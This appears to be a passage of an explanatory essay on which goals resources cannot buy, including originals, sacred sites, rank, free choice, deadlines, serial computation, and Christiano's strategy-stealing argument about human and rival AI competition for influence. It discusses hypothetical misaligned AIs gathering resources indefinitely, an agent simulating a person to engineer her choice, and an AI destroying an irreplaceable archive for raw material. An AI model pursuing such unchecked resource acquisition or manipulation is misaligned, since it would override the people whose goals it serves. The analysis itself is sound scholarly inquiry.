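| Sweater owned by President Kennedy | 36% | 82% |
| Dinosaur bone | 53% | 62% |
| Moon rock | 61% | 58% |

The two groups differed mainly over the objects linked to a person. Indian respondents' valuations of the original sweater and its duplicate did not differ reliably. In a follow-up with 609 people, the sweater belonged to each respondent's favourite living celebrity. Indian respondents then valued the original more than the duplicate, but by a smaller margin than the Americans did. Gjersoe and colleagues suggest that individualistic cultures place more value on objects connected to unique people.

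Respondents probably didn't price originals higher only because they knew collectors care about them, since the ratings for price, wanting to own the object and museum-worthiness were closely correlated. Duplicates kept a good part of the original's value in every case, which suggests that generic resources can supply much, but not all, of what people want from these objects.

Psychologists and philosophers differ on why people want a particular thing rather than a substitute. Bloom, in *Why We Like What We Like*, proposes that people instinctively believe an individual thing has an invisible essence that even a perfect duplicate lacks. One of his examples is a tape measure of Kennedy's that sold for about $50,000. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals instead to the attachments people form to things that are part of their lives, even things of no great value,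 and to the pain of breaking those attachments.

Ownership also affects whether one object can replace another. In *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016), preschoolers judged that the victim of a theft could take back her own property but could not take an identical object that belonged to the thief.

A defender of convertibility can respond differently to each of these explanations. If the only reason to keep a toy were the pain of losing it, a swap that nobody noticed would do no harm. But people often notice. The University of Bristol describes a girl called Laurel who lost a toy mouse. Someone knitted her a copy from a photograph, and she was delighted with it, but she noticed the difference and never became as attached to it.

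Even if the preference rests on a belief in essences, Bostrom can't easily dismiss it as a mistake that a very intelligent agent would see through. He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (the *orthogonality thesis*). He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom allows that such a man might be irrational but sees no reason why he couldn't be excellent at planning. An agent that wants one particular portrait is much less strange than a man who doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays.

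A more promising reply is that the agent's goal determines what counts as the same thing. At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main shrine every twenty years on one of two neighbouring plots, and worshippers regard it as the same shrine, so timber and labour can renew it. Bostrom points out that software agents able to copy themselves need not care which copy survives, so machines may have fewer attachments to particular things than people do.

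### A state that no machine can copy

The duplicates discussed so far were assumed to be perfect, but quantum physics makes some exact copies impossible. Under the *no-cloning theorem*, which William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published in 1982 and Dennis Dieks proved independently, no machine can exactly copy every unknown quantum state.

The proof considers a single qubit. Suppose a machine turns a 0 and a blank into two 0s, written |00⟩, and a 1 and a blank into |11⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that if the input is a combination of states, the output is the same combination of their outputs. Given an equal combination of 0 and 1, the machine must therefore produce

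|00⟩ + |11⟩

But two independent copies of the input would be

(|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩) = |00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩

(Both lines leave out the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1.) Measuring both qubits always gives matching results for the first state, but gives different results half the time for the second. So the machine has failed to copy its input and has made a Bell pair instead.

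More energy doesn't make it possible to copy an unknown qubit perfectly. Given one such qubit, the best possible all-purpose copier makes two imperfect copies, each with a five in six chance of passing a test for the original state.

The physicist Stephen Wiesner had already thought of a use for such uncopyable states. In his scheme, a banknote carries a row of qubits, each in one of four states that the bank chooses at random and keeps secret. A forger trying to turn one genuine note into two has at most a 3/4 chance of success per qubit. With 100 qubits, the chance that both notes pass is at most (3/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

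The bank knows which states to prepare, so it can print as many copies of a note as it likes. An agent in the bank's position could therefore convert energy and matter into these notes quite easily. A forger doesn't know the states and can't extract them from a single note, however much energy they use.

The no-cloning theorem has little to do with why people love old paintings. Heat constantly jostles a painting's atoms, so even the original doesn't keep the same exact quantum state from one moment to the next. A state that can't be copied also need not be tied to one object, because physicists can *teleport* it to a different particle, which destroys it in the first one.

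### Places

In the 1960s engineers cut the ancient temples of Abu Simbel in Egypt into blocks and rebuilt them 65 metres higher, above the lake forming behind a new dam. The work cost about $40 million and saved the original temples. Their old site is now under water, and the money could not give that stretch of riverbank to anyone who wanted it.

One of the strange machine goals Bostrom lists, counting the grains of sand on Boracay, is tied to a place. An agent can always use energy and matter to make more paperclips or calculate more digits of pi, but it needs that island to count Boracay's sand, because counting sand on a replica would not achieve the goal.

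Attachments to places don't always cause conflict, because some agents care about nearby places and others hardly do. Suppose two parties have to divide the universe. The first values everything near the Earth at 100 and everything further away at 1. The second has the opposite tastes. If the first party gets a share n of the nearby resources and a share d of the distant ones, and the second gets the rest, the outcome is worth

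V₁ = 100n + d

V₂ = (1 − n) + 100(1 − d)

Dividing everything equally gives each party 50.5. If the first party instead takes everything nearby and the second takes everything distant, each gets 100, or 99% of what it would get from owning the whole universe. Both are almost twice as well off, although the total matter and energy hasn't changed.

Now suppose both parties value the nearby resources at 100 and the distant ones at 1. The second party's value becomes 100(1 − n) + (1 − d), so

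V₁ + V₂ = 101

however they divide things. Whatever one gains, the other loses.

| Division | Opposite tastes | Same tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of everything | 50.5 and 50.5 | 50.5 and 50.5 |
| Nearby to the first party, distant to the second | 100 and 100 | 100 and 1 |

A single site may be impossible to divide. Some Jews hope to see a Third Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the Al-Aqsa Mosque stands. Many Muslims would mourn if anyone destroyed the mosque to make room for a temple. Building any number of temples and mosques elsewhere would not settle what should stand on this site.

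A larger offer can compensate the party that loses the site if that party has some other want that additional resources would keep satisfying. In the example, the distant resources are worth only 1 to that party, far too little to make up for losing 100. If there were a thousand times as much out there, and its value to the party rose in proportion, it would be worth 1,000 and the party would gladly take it instead of the site. But if the party's other wants are already nearly satisfied, even another thousand galaxies won't make up for the loss.

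Offering more money can also increase opposition to a deal. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence among people who regarded the disputed issue as sacred. These people became less opposed when the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

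Groups that want the same site can sometimes take turns using it. Jews and Muslims use separate parts of the Cave of the Patriarchs in Hebron for most of the year, and each community has the whole building to itself on ten days a year. This requires both sides to accept a looser goal than permanent possession.

Conflicts of this kind may become more prominent as people get richer. Forethought notes that people with different outlooks agree today about the value of health and wealth, partly because these help with so many goals. Once everyone has enough of both, and technology allows people to pursue more specific aims, much of that agreement will probably disappear. For example, two groups that now cooperate on hospitals and clean water may eventually have enough of these and be left only with their dispute over the temple.

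### Rank

Many wishes depend on rank. One is the wish to be richer than everyone else, which no amount of wealth can satisfy for a whole group. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called the things people want in this way *positional goods*. He included things that are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, such as top jobs, and things that crowding spoils, such as a quiet house in the country.

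In *Is more always better?* (1998), the researchers Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices:

- you earn $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000;
- you earn $100,000 a year and other people earn $200,000.

About half chose the first, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead of everyone else. In similar questions about other goods, respondents cared most about relative position for attractiveness and a supervisor's praise, and least for holiday time. These were hypothetical choices by people at one university, so the exact proportion may not mean much. But the variation between goods suggests that respondents were thinking about each one, and that many human wants are only partly about rank.

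One agent can certainly convert resources into rank, by hiring better coaches or buying a bigger house. It can't do so if its rivals match it. Suppose two rivals compete for a single prize, each values it at V units of resources, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If the first spends s₁ and the second s₂, the first can expect a net gain of

V × s₁/(s₁ + s₂) − s₁

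The second rival faces the same problem, and once each uses resources worth V/4, neither can do better by changing how much it uses. Each then has a 50% chance of winning, the same as if they had agreed to toss a coin, but together they have used up resources worth half the prize. If energy became ten times as plentiful and each rival valued the prize at ten times as many joules, each would use ten times as much energy and still have a 50% chance.

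A goal of this kind therefore gives an agent a strong reason to gather resources, even though a group can't convert them into what its members want. The competition can continue as long as the rivals have enough resources to keep competing.

An agent with enough technology could try to achieve a goal about rank by building inferior competitors. A runner who wants to finish in the top 1% of a race could manufacture thousands of slow robots and enter them. Whether this satisfies her depends on whom she wants to beat. Computers have played chess better than any human for many years, but grandmasters still compete for the human world championship. Stronger machines don't count in that contest, so adding weaker ones wouldn't improve a player's rank.

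Another way out is to have more kinds of competition. Someone who will never be the world's best sprinter may be content to be the best in her village, or at a sport that few people play. This works for people who want to excel at something, but not for someone who wants to win the Olympic 100 metres.

### Other people's choices

A supervisor's praise is worth having partly because the supervisor could have withheld it. In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre similarly argues that someone who wants to be loved doesn't want to own an automaton, and that a lover whose beloved turned into one would find himself alone.

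Money can buy the outward signs of an honour. In 2014 the biologist James Watson sold his Nobel medal at auction for almost $4.8 million. Buying it did not make the businessman Alisher Usmanov a Nobel laureate, and he gave it back to Watson. If anyone could buy the prize itself, it would no longer be the honour that people want.

An agent that forces or rewires someone to say yes gets a yes, but not the free choice it wanted. This is a problem for the earlier idea of absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent can't both guarantee a person's answer whatever that person thinks and get an answer that depends on what the person thinks. It could give up its control, but then it would risk a refusal.

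Resources still help in many ways. They can pay for the journey to meet someone, or for enough free time to be good company. They can also help an agent meet a great many people. If each stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of falling in love with it, and it meets ten million of them, the chance that at least one does is

1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%

An agent that wants somebody to love it can therefore convert resources into love quite reliably, without deceiving or altering any of those ten million people. But if it wants one particular person to love it, the others don't help.

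Computation raises a harder case, because an agent might simulate that person in detail, try a million approaches on the simulation, and use the one that worked. She would hear only true statements and could walk away at any time, yet the agent would have known her answer in advance. Philosophers disagree about whether a choice can be free if someone else has arranged the circumstances to produce it. An agent that cares whether her choice is free would have to decide what it means by "free" before it could know whether more computation would help.

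Copying the person wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because the duplicate would make her own choice and would not be the person the agent first loved. Even young children seem to have doubts about such duplicates. In Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom's *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, five- and six-year-olds watched a machine that appeared to copy a live hamster. They thought the second hamster shared more of the first one's physical properties than its memories. If memories are physical, a perfect copy would have them too, but it would remember events that happened to the original.

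Trust works in a similar way. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners can't rely on it. He suggests that it might make keeping its promises a final goal and let others inspect its goals to confirm this. In that case, changing what it wants would earn the agent trust that more energy would not.

### Guarding what cannot be replaced

Bostrom's argument about an agent attached only to its home planet applies to many of these goods. He argues that such an agent would still use outside resources to defend the planet and plan for it. He thinks it might keep gathering resources indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns, because gathering more would keep getting easier.

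An agent that cared only about the Earth would still have a use for distant rocks and the energy to steer them, because they might help protect the planet. The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will make the Earth too hot for life in roughly a billion years. In *Astronomical engineering* (2001), Korycansky, Laughlin and Adams calculated that repeatedly steering a large asteroid or comet past the Earth could gradually move the planet into a wider, cooler orbit. But a steering error could make the object hit the Earth and kill almost everything on it.

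How much protection resources can buy depends on which risks they reduce. Suppose the chance of losing a particular good each year is

h = f + g/r

where r is the amount of resources spent on guarding it, g is the part of the risk that guards reduce, and f is the part they can't. If the risk stays the same every year, the good will last 1/h years on average. Let g be 1% and f one in a million. One unit of resources then preserves the good for about 100 years, a thousand units for about 91,000 years, and a million units for about 990,000 years. Beyond that, even an unlimited amount would add only about 10,000 years, because the average can never exceed a million. Bostrom's argument for collecting without end needs f to be zero, or it needs further spending to keep uncovering ways to reduce f.

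Protecting something can also interfere with enjoying it. Visitors' breath damaged the prehistoric paintings in the Lascaux cave in France, so the government closed it to the public in 1963. Tourists now visit nearby replicas, which satisfy much of the demand to see the paintings and make it easier to keep people away from the originals.

Guarding does less to secure other particular goods. A fence can protect a sacred site, but it can't make two rival claims to the site compatible. Guards who never let a person leave would keep her safe, but they would destroy the freedom that made her love worth having. An agent that cares about its home planet can't burn that planet for fuel, so the goal removes some matter from the agent's stock of generic resources as well as giving it a use for the rest.

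All this applies only while the good exists. In 1990 thieves stole thirteen works of art from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston, which now offers $10 million for their return. Money might help to find the works if they survive, but it can't bring them back if someone has burned them.

Physics doesn't obviously forbid an extremely advanced agent from gathering up the ashes and putting every atom back where it was, and some people would accept the result as the original, very thoroughly repaired. But the agent would need a record of where the atoms had been, such as a detailed scan made before the fire. Without one, some of the information would have left with the light of the flames, and an agent that started later could never catch up with that light.

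In September 2018, a fire destroyed most of the 20 million objects in Brazil's National Museum. Three months earlier, the national development bank had agreed to fund a renovation that included fire protection, but the museum hadn't yet received the money. After the fire, the same funds could pay for a new building, but they couldn't replace the museum's recordings of languages that nobody speaks any more.

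## What if a goal has a deadline, or needs steps that cannot be hurried?

The grant to Brazil's National Museum might have saved the collection if it had arrived a few months earlier. Energy and matter can also come too late, because they are too far away, because the work consists of steps that must be done one after another, or because the goal itself requires a certain amount of time to pass.

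### Resources that are too far away

Nothing travels faster than light, so a star a million light years away can't help with a goal on Earth that is due in a century. If the agent has to send for its resources, the order and the delivery must both fit within the century, so it can use only what lies within 50 light years. Roughly 2,000 stars are that close, out of more than a hundred billion in the Milky Way. Doubling the time allowed doubles the distance and gives the agent about eight times as many stars.

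Even an agent with no deadline can't reach everything, because space is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Toby Ord (2021) calculates that a signal sent today could eventually reach places now up to 16.5 billion light years away, but no farther. This region, called the *affectable universe*, contains less than 5% of the observable galaxies. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already outside it. A round trip covers the distance twice, so an agent on Earth could get something back only from half as far away, a region with an eighth of the volume. These figures assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating as the standard model predicts.

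An agent can use resources to overcome distance, but not efficiently. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilization that spreads out at the speed of light and sends back all the matter it can. It would collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, but this is only 7.7% of the mass within reach, because moving the matter uses up the rest. Even this estimate assumes the civilization can use dark matter as fuel.

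If the civilization leaves the matter where it is, it will eventually lose contact with its distant parts. Sandberg and colleagues point out that this is a serious loss if value requires contact, for example if the goal is knowledge shared across the whole civilization. A civilization with that goal would gain little by expanding far beyond its own supercluster. One that cares about happiness or beauty wherever it occurs would still gain by expanding, and one that fears invasion might welcome the separation.

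Distance also slows individual computers. A message would take 326 million years to cross the supercluster-sized computer that Sandberg and colleagues describe. Light travels only six centimetres during one cycle of a processor that runs at five billion cycles a second, and real signals are slower. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) notes that a signal can no longer cross an entire chip in one cycle.

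Prada and Mali (2025), in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, describe a bound that a researcher named Fisher derived from this delay in 1988. The reasoning for three-dimensional space is short:

1. In a time t, signals can connect only those processors that lie within a distance proportional to t.
2. The number of processors that fit in this space is proportional to t³.
3. Each processor can perform a number of steps proportional to t.

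The machine can therefore do work at most proportional to t⁴. If the work grows sixteenfold, the minimum time doubles, even if processors are free and the task splits up perfectly. Prada and Mali add that heat has to leave through the machine's surface, which grows only as t². If every step erases a bit, the total work can then grow only as t³, so eight times as much work doubles the minimum time.

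### Steps that have to follow one another

Most tasks can't be split entirely into parts that run at the same time. Amdahl (1967), then a computer designer at IBM, observed that about 40% of computer instructions were for managing data, and that this work seemed sequential. Even if designers could halve this work, he argued, it would limit a machine with many processors to five to seven times the speed of one.

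Amdahl's paper contained no equations, but engineers now express his argument as *Amdahl's law*:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and N is the number of processors. The parallel part takes 1/N of its original time, while the rest takes as long as before. In an example from Saylor Academy, p is 0.95. If the job takes 20 hours on one processor, 19 hours can be divided among many processors and the remaining hour cannot.

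| Processors | Time taken | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 2 hours 54 minutes | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1 hour 11 minutes | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 1 minute | 19.6 |
| No limit | 1 hour | 20 |

Nineteen processors are enough to finish in two hours, but no number of them can finish in 59 minutes.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people rarely use a bigger computer to do the same job. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, a machine with 1,024 processors achieved speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics simulations. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so Amdahl's law seemed to allow speedups of only about 110 to 200. But the researchers had made the problems larger to suit the machine, which added parallel work and hardly any serial work. If the machine spends a share s of its time on serial work, it does

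N − (N − 1)s

times as much work as one processor would do in the same time. With 1,024 processors and s at 5%, that is about 973 times as much.

The two formulas are compatible because Gustafson's gives the amount of work an agent can finish by a deadline, while Amdahl's gives the time needed for a fixed task. A thousand more processors can be very useful to an agent that wants to calculate as many protein structures as possible by next year, but they may make almost no difference to one that needs the answer to a single long calculation by then.

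Some tasks may be almost entirely serial, meaning that their steps must be done in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares many easy sudoku puzzles with one hard puzzle that takes the same total work. Extra processors can fill in the easy puzzles simultaneously, but in the hard one each number depends on others. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems a single processor can solve fairly quickly have no efficient parallel method, and Liu and colleagues assume this without proving it. One of their examples of a serial task is predicting the positions of many colliding particles. They acknowledge that particular cases may still have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be good enough.

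An agent can sometimes save steps by using far more hardware. At the extreme, it could prepare a table with the answer to every possible question and look up the one it needs. For yes-or-no questions 200 bits long, the table would need 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ entries. Even if each entry took only one atom of hydrogen, the lightest element, the table would weigh more than 1,300 Suns. The agent would also have to work out all the answers beforehand.

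A faster processor helps with serial work too, but chip makers have raised clock speeds only modestly since about 2005. A buyer today can get a thousand times as many processors much more easily than one processor a thousand times as fast. Physics imposes a similar trade-off. According to Lloyd, making a computer more serial requires compressing it, which reduces its memory, and only a black hole would be entirely serial.

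### Objects that take a long computation to produce

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed a measure called *logical depth*, which is high for objects that have a short description but take a long computation to produce. The abstract of his paper, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), gives the digits of pi and the human body as examples of deep objects. A perfect crystal, a gas and a random sequence are shallow.

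A program's length doesn't determine how long it takes to run. A short program can print a trillion zeros about as fast as the machine can write them. A program that prints a trillion random digits has to contain the whole list, but it can print them just as quickly. A short program can also produce a trillion digits of pi, but it has to do a lot of arithmetic first.

A machine could also print pi quickly from a stored list of digits, so the definition has to exclude this shortcut. In Bennett's later account, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), an object has depth d, with s bits of significance, if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be shortened by at least s bits. The program that contains the list is a trillion digits long when a few lines would do, and it is quick only because the digits were computed beforehand.

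Bennett's *slow-growth law* says that a fast process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with small probability. In outline, the proof is that if it could, making the shallow object quickly and then running the process on it would give a fast program for the deep object that could barely be shortened, which contradicts the definition of depth. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof than earlier ones. The exception allows for luck, since a process that tosses coins might happen to produce the first hundred binary digits of pi, though the chance is less than one in 10³⁰.

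Bennett (1994) illustrates the law with a bottle of sterile nutrient. The second law of thermodynamics allows the nutrient to turn into bacteria, because that would lower its free energy. But this is overwhelmingly unlikely to happen quickly without a bacterium to start the process. If someone adds one, bacteria soon fill the bottle. Adding that one bacterium hardly changes the bottle's free energy, so an agent with a large supply of nutrient and no bacteria lacks something that more free energy would not provide.

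Copying a deep object is easy compared with making the first one, and the copies are about as deep as the original, so an agent has to do the long computation only once. Bennett also describes *wise* objects, which are deep objects that make it easy to produce many others, such as a table of solutions to a whole family of hard problems. An agent that knows what it will need can prepare such a table well before a deadline.

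*Organized Complexity* (2016) suggests that the slow-growth law matches the intuition that new structures in biology, culture and technology can't appear quickly. The analogy is reasonable, but the law measures time in computing steps rather than years. A billion steps take about a second on an ordinary processor and more than thirty years at one step a second. Faster machines still have to run every step, but they can finish much sooner, up to the physical limits on their speed.

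### Goals that include a length of time

For Bennett, a deep object contains evidence of a long history, but an object can contain that evidence without having the history. Suppose an agent simulates five centuries of a forest's growth in a week, then builds a real forest to match, complete with tree rings and rotting trunks. The new forest would not be 500 years old, though biologists might be unable to tell it from an old one and it could be just as good for owls.

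An agent that wants a forest of that age can plant one now and wait until the 2520s. It can use its resources to protect the trees from fire and disease in the meantime, but not to bring the date forward. Relativity offers almost no help, since moving the forest far from the Earth's gravity, where clocks run slightly faster, would save only about eleven seconds in 500 years.

Money can buy an old forest, but this only changes who owns it. However rich the world becomes, it can't have more 500-year-old forests in 2100 than there were forests in 1600.

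Some goods are defined partly by how long they take, and technology can't shorten that time even if it can reproduce their other qualities. By law, Scotch whisky has to spend at least three years in oak casks. A chemist might learn to reproduce the taste in an afternoon, which would satisfy many drinkers, but the result would not legally be Scotch. Similarly, a couple who want to keep a promise to each other for fifty years can't do it in ten, however hard they try.

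### Minds that run faster or pause

A software mind might avoid much of this waiting by pausing, as the dormant civilizations described earlier would, or by running on faster hardware. Sandberg and colleagues argue that how long a wait feels would matter to such a mind, rather than how many years pass outside. But the members of a civilization would have to agree to pause, and some might be less patient than others.

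Running software faster works well for goals about experience or computation. If two software minds want to spend a thousand years together, they could run a thousand times faster and do it in one calendar year. At the same speed, a mind that wants to think about a proof for a century could finish in about five weeks. Whether the two minds' year counts as a thousand years of friendship depends on whether they care about experienced time or calendar time.

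Fast minds would have to stay close together to communicate without long delays. To a mind running a million times faster than a human, sending a message at the speed of light to the other side of the Earth and getting a reply would seem to take a day and a half. These delays would matter less for goals that can be pursued separately in many places than for goals that require everyone to stay up to date.

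Pausing helps an agent that wants to *see* an old forest. It could plant the trees, stop its own mind, and experience the next 500 years as an instant. (A biological traveller could get a similar effect by flying out and back at close to the speed of light, but ageing only five years while the Earth aged 500 would take at least 9 × 10¹⁸ joules per kilogram, about a month of the world's electricity.) But pausing doesn't help an agent that wants the forest to be 500 years old by 2100. Running its mind faster would give that agent more time to think, but the trees would still grow at their usual rate.

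Whether a software mind can keep a promise while paused depends on what it promised. It could keep a promise never to reveal a secret by staying paused for fifty years, but pausing would break a promise to keep an elderly friend company. Running faster wouldn't help either, because the friend would still live through each day at the ordinary speed. Simulating the friend at high speed wouldn't keep the promise, because the software mind made it to the person outside the simulation.

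Once a goal's deadline has passed, neither acting faster nor waiting longer can achieve it. Roald Amundsen's expedition was the first to reach the South Pole, in December 1911. No later traveller could be first, even by getting there faster, staying longer or building a city there.

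## Can an AI gather resources first and settle its goal later?

Many goals have no deadline, and people may choose better if they think for longer. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applies this to the far future with his idea of flexible influence. He imagines a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and an AI with its own goals controls 1%. The AI knows what it wants, but the humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano argues that the humans can take their time without falling behind, provided that their own AI systems gather resources as well as the rival does and hold them for later.

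His assumption is that for any strategy the rival could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Making money is the easiest case, because the humans' AI can follow the same business plan as the rival and direct the profits to the humans.

In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes a utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, competing with a paperclip maximizer. Both fight or bargain for the same matter in the same ways, so an observer could tell them apart only at the end, when one builds happy minds and the other builds paperclips.

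### Copying a rival

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself, without needing to see her opponent play it. Similarly, Christiano expects the humans' AI to find good plans by whatever method the rival would have used, rather than by watching the rival and imitating it.

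The computer engineer Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how this could work when the rival plans for a particular goal and the humans' AI has no such goal to plan for. Christiano replied that the assumption is exactly that a good plan for a particular long-term goal can be turned into a good plan for getting flexible influence. Even an AI that understood nothing about its users could look for a strategy that would help with many different goals. *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, an earlier post by Jessica Taylor, quotes his similar remark that his way of comparing AI systems is meaningful only because many different values share instrumental subgoals.

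The figure of 99% comes from a theorem in Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and the rules then divide a fixed total of shares among the players, treating them all alike. If 99 players face one rival, the argument goes like this:

1. Each of the 99 chooses an action by the same method as the rival, with the same probabilities.
2. Because the rules treat everyone alike, all 100 players can expect equal shares.
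3. The rival therefore expects 1% and the other 99 players expect 99% between them.

The same method works for larger rivals, but only if the majority can split into groups as big as the opposition. A coalition with two thirds of the players can guarantee itself two thirds of the shares. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that, in some games, a coalition just short of two thirds can't get more than half.

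Taylor acknowledges that real agents are in different situations. A rival beside a river might build a dam, which an agent in a desert can't copy. The desert agent would have to copy something more general, such as a method for choosing the best power source at any site, and she says it isn't obvious how to work out such a method from the rival's behaviour.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its users intend. If people can build very capable AI but can't align it, a paperclip maximizer can use AI that they can't. He thinks the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on. Among the 23 readers of his post who estimated how likely he was to be right about this, the median answer was 28%, though this is a small, self-selected group.

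### Shares of resources and shares of value

Wei Dai also noticed that people used the assumption's name both for the claim that humans can keep their share of influence and for the claim that keeping it will get them most of what they want. Taylor's theorem supports only the first claim, because it covers how influence is divided but not what anyone does with it.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, everyone gathers them equally well, and people end up with 99. The table compares what they achieve with the best they could have done if they had owned all 100 units and nothing had been lost.

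| What people turn out to want | Share of the best outcome they achieve |
|---|---|
| As many happy lives as possible | 99% |
| A comfortable world that needs only ten units | 100% |
| Happy lives for half the value, and for the other half an original that somebody has destroyed | 49.5% |
| One holy site, which the rival controls | 0% |

A low conversion rate does not by itself change these percentages. If a unit makes a million paperclips but supports only one happy life, people with 99 units can still support 99% as many lives as they could with all 100. But people can lose much more when different goals need different resources. Suppose the rival needs metal, and people copy it and gather 99 units of metal before discovering that they need fertile soil. If each unit of metal converts into a tenth of a unit of soil, they can get 9.9 units of soil, when they could have gathered 99 from the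 start.

Wei Dai objected that the rival might use up things that humans would later want, and that the humans' AI might copy it before they found out what they wanted. Dai then withdrew the objection because Christiano had described gathering first as a temporary arrangement, lasting perhaps a thousand years, which would end before anyone had access to most of the universe's resources.

That is a good answer for generic resources. No AI could get more than a thousand light years from the Earth in that time, so almost every star would remain untouched. But the region it could reach includes the Earth, which contains nearly all the particular places, objects and people that humans might later decide they care about.

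People might also fail to recognise what is worth gathering. Wei Dai's examples include strategic locations, reputations and technologies that take a long time to develop. Christiano replied that if users expect a rival's resources to be more useful than their own, their AI can infer that they would prefer it to gather the same resources. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman machine, where you may know that your opponent is getting into a better position but can't do anything about it unless you hand every move to a machine of your own.

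In Christiano's design, people would do something close to this. Their AI would learn from an even more capable one, whose judgements about resources would reflect everything rival AIs know. People would still decide what the resources were eventually for. So his answer depends on solving alignment well enough for people to trust judgements they can't check.

An AI may also have to make some decisions before it has thought much. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, and a driver who works out beforehand that his opponent will do this may already have lost. Wei Dai worries that an AI racing to gather resources could miss such chances to commit by computing too much first. Lukas Finnveden replied that only certain discoveries should matter. Learning how other agents bargain might do harm, but working out how to cool computers better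 would not.

### Keeping what might turn out to matter

Christiano thinks our actions now hardly change which outcomes are possible in the long run, because those depend mostly on distant stars. He accepts that expanding into space sooner would give us more resources, but expects our decisions to change the timing by only decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. This is plausible for energy and matter, but information can be lost permanently, as when burning the only copy of a book rules out every future in which somebody reads it.

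Economists have studied decisions like this since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry, in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, considered choices that nobody can undo. Suppose an AI could pulp an archive for raw material worth 1 unit. There is a 10% chance that people will later value the archive at 50 units. Otherwise they will have no interest in it, and the AI can pulp it then. Keeping it until they know is worth

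0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1 = 5.9

which is much better than the 1 unit the AI could have now. The table also shows what happens if the chance is only 1%.

| Decision | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pulp the archive now | 1 | 1 |
| Commit to keeping it forever | 5 | 0.5 |
| Keep it for now and decide later | 5.9 | 1.49 |

If the AI had to settle the matter today, it should pulp the archive in the second case, because 1 is more than 0.5. But it does better still by keeping the archive until people know what they want. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula for the advantage, called the *option value*:

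E[max(keep, pulp)] − max(E[keep], E[pulp])

E means the expected value. The first term is for an agent that chooses after learning the answer, and the second is for one that must choose beforehand. In the example, the option value is 0.9 when the chance is 10% and 0.49 when it is 1%. The option value doesn't depend on the agent disliking risk, and it can't be negative, because an agent that learns the answer can still make the choice it would have made without it.

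The economists mostly considered forests and valleys whose benefits were uncertain. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies similar reasoning to uncertainty about people's future preferences, which is much closer to Christiano's problem.

Waiting is worthwhile only if people can learn something in the meantime, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* emphasises. It also has to be worth the delay. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers a project that costs 1 unit and is equally likely to return 4 units or nothing. Starting now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits to see which it will be can avoid the bad project, so waiting is worth

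½ × (4 − 1) × β = 1.5β

where β is what a unit received later is worth today. The investor should wait only if β is more than 2/3.

In a race for resources, an AI can lose a lot by waiting. If it can double its resources every year, the one unit it gets from pulping the archive will become eight in three years. That is more than 5.9, so if people need three years to decide, pulping the archive now has the higher expected value. The OECD gives a similar warning about climate change. Spending on prevention may be irreversible, but so is the warming that happens while governments wait for better evidence.

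An AI could reduce the conflict by scanning the archive first, which would preserve the text but not the original pages. In the long run, it would also give up little by leaving the whole Earth alone, since the Earth's mass is about three millionths of the Sun's and it receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. It would give up much more at the beginning, when nearly all the mines, power stations and factories are on the Earth and losing a few years' growth could let a rival get ahead.

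How much option value matters in practice seems to vary. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to learn more was over 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement.

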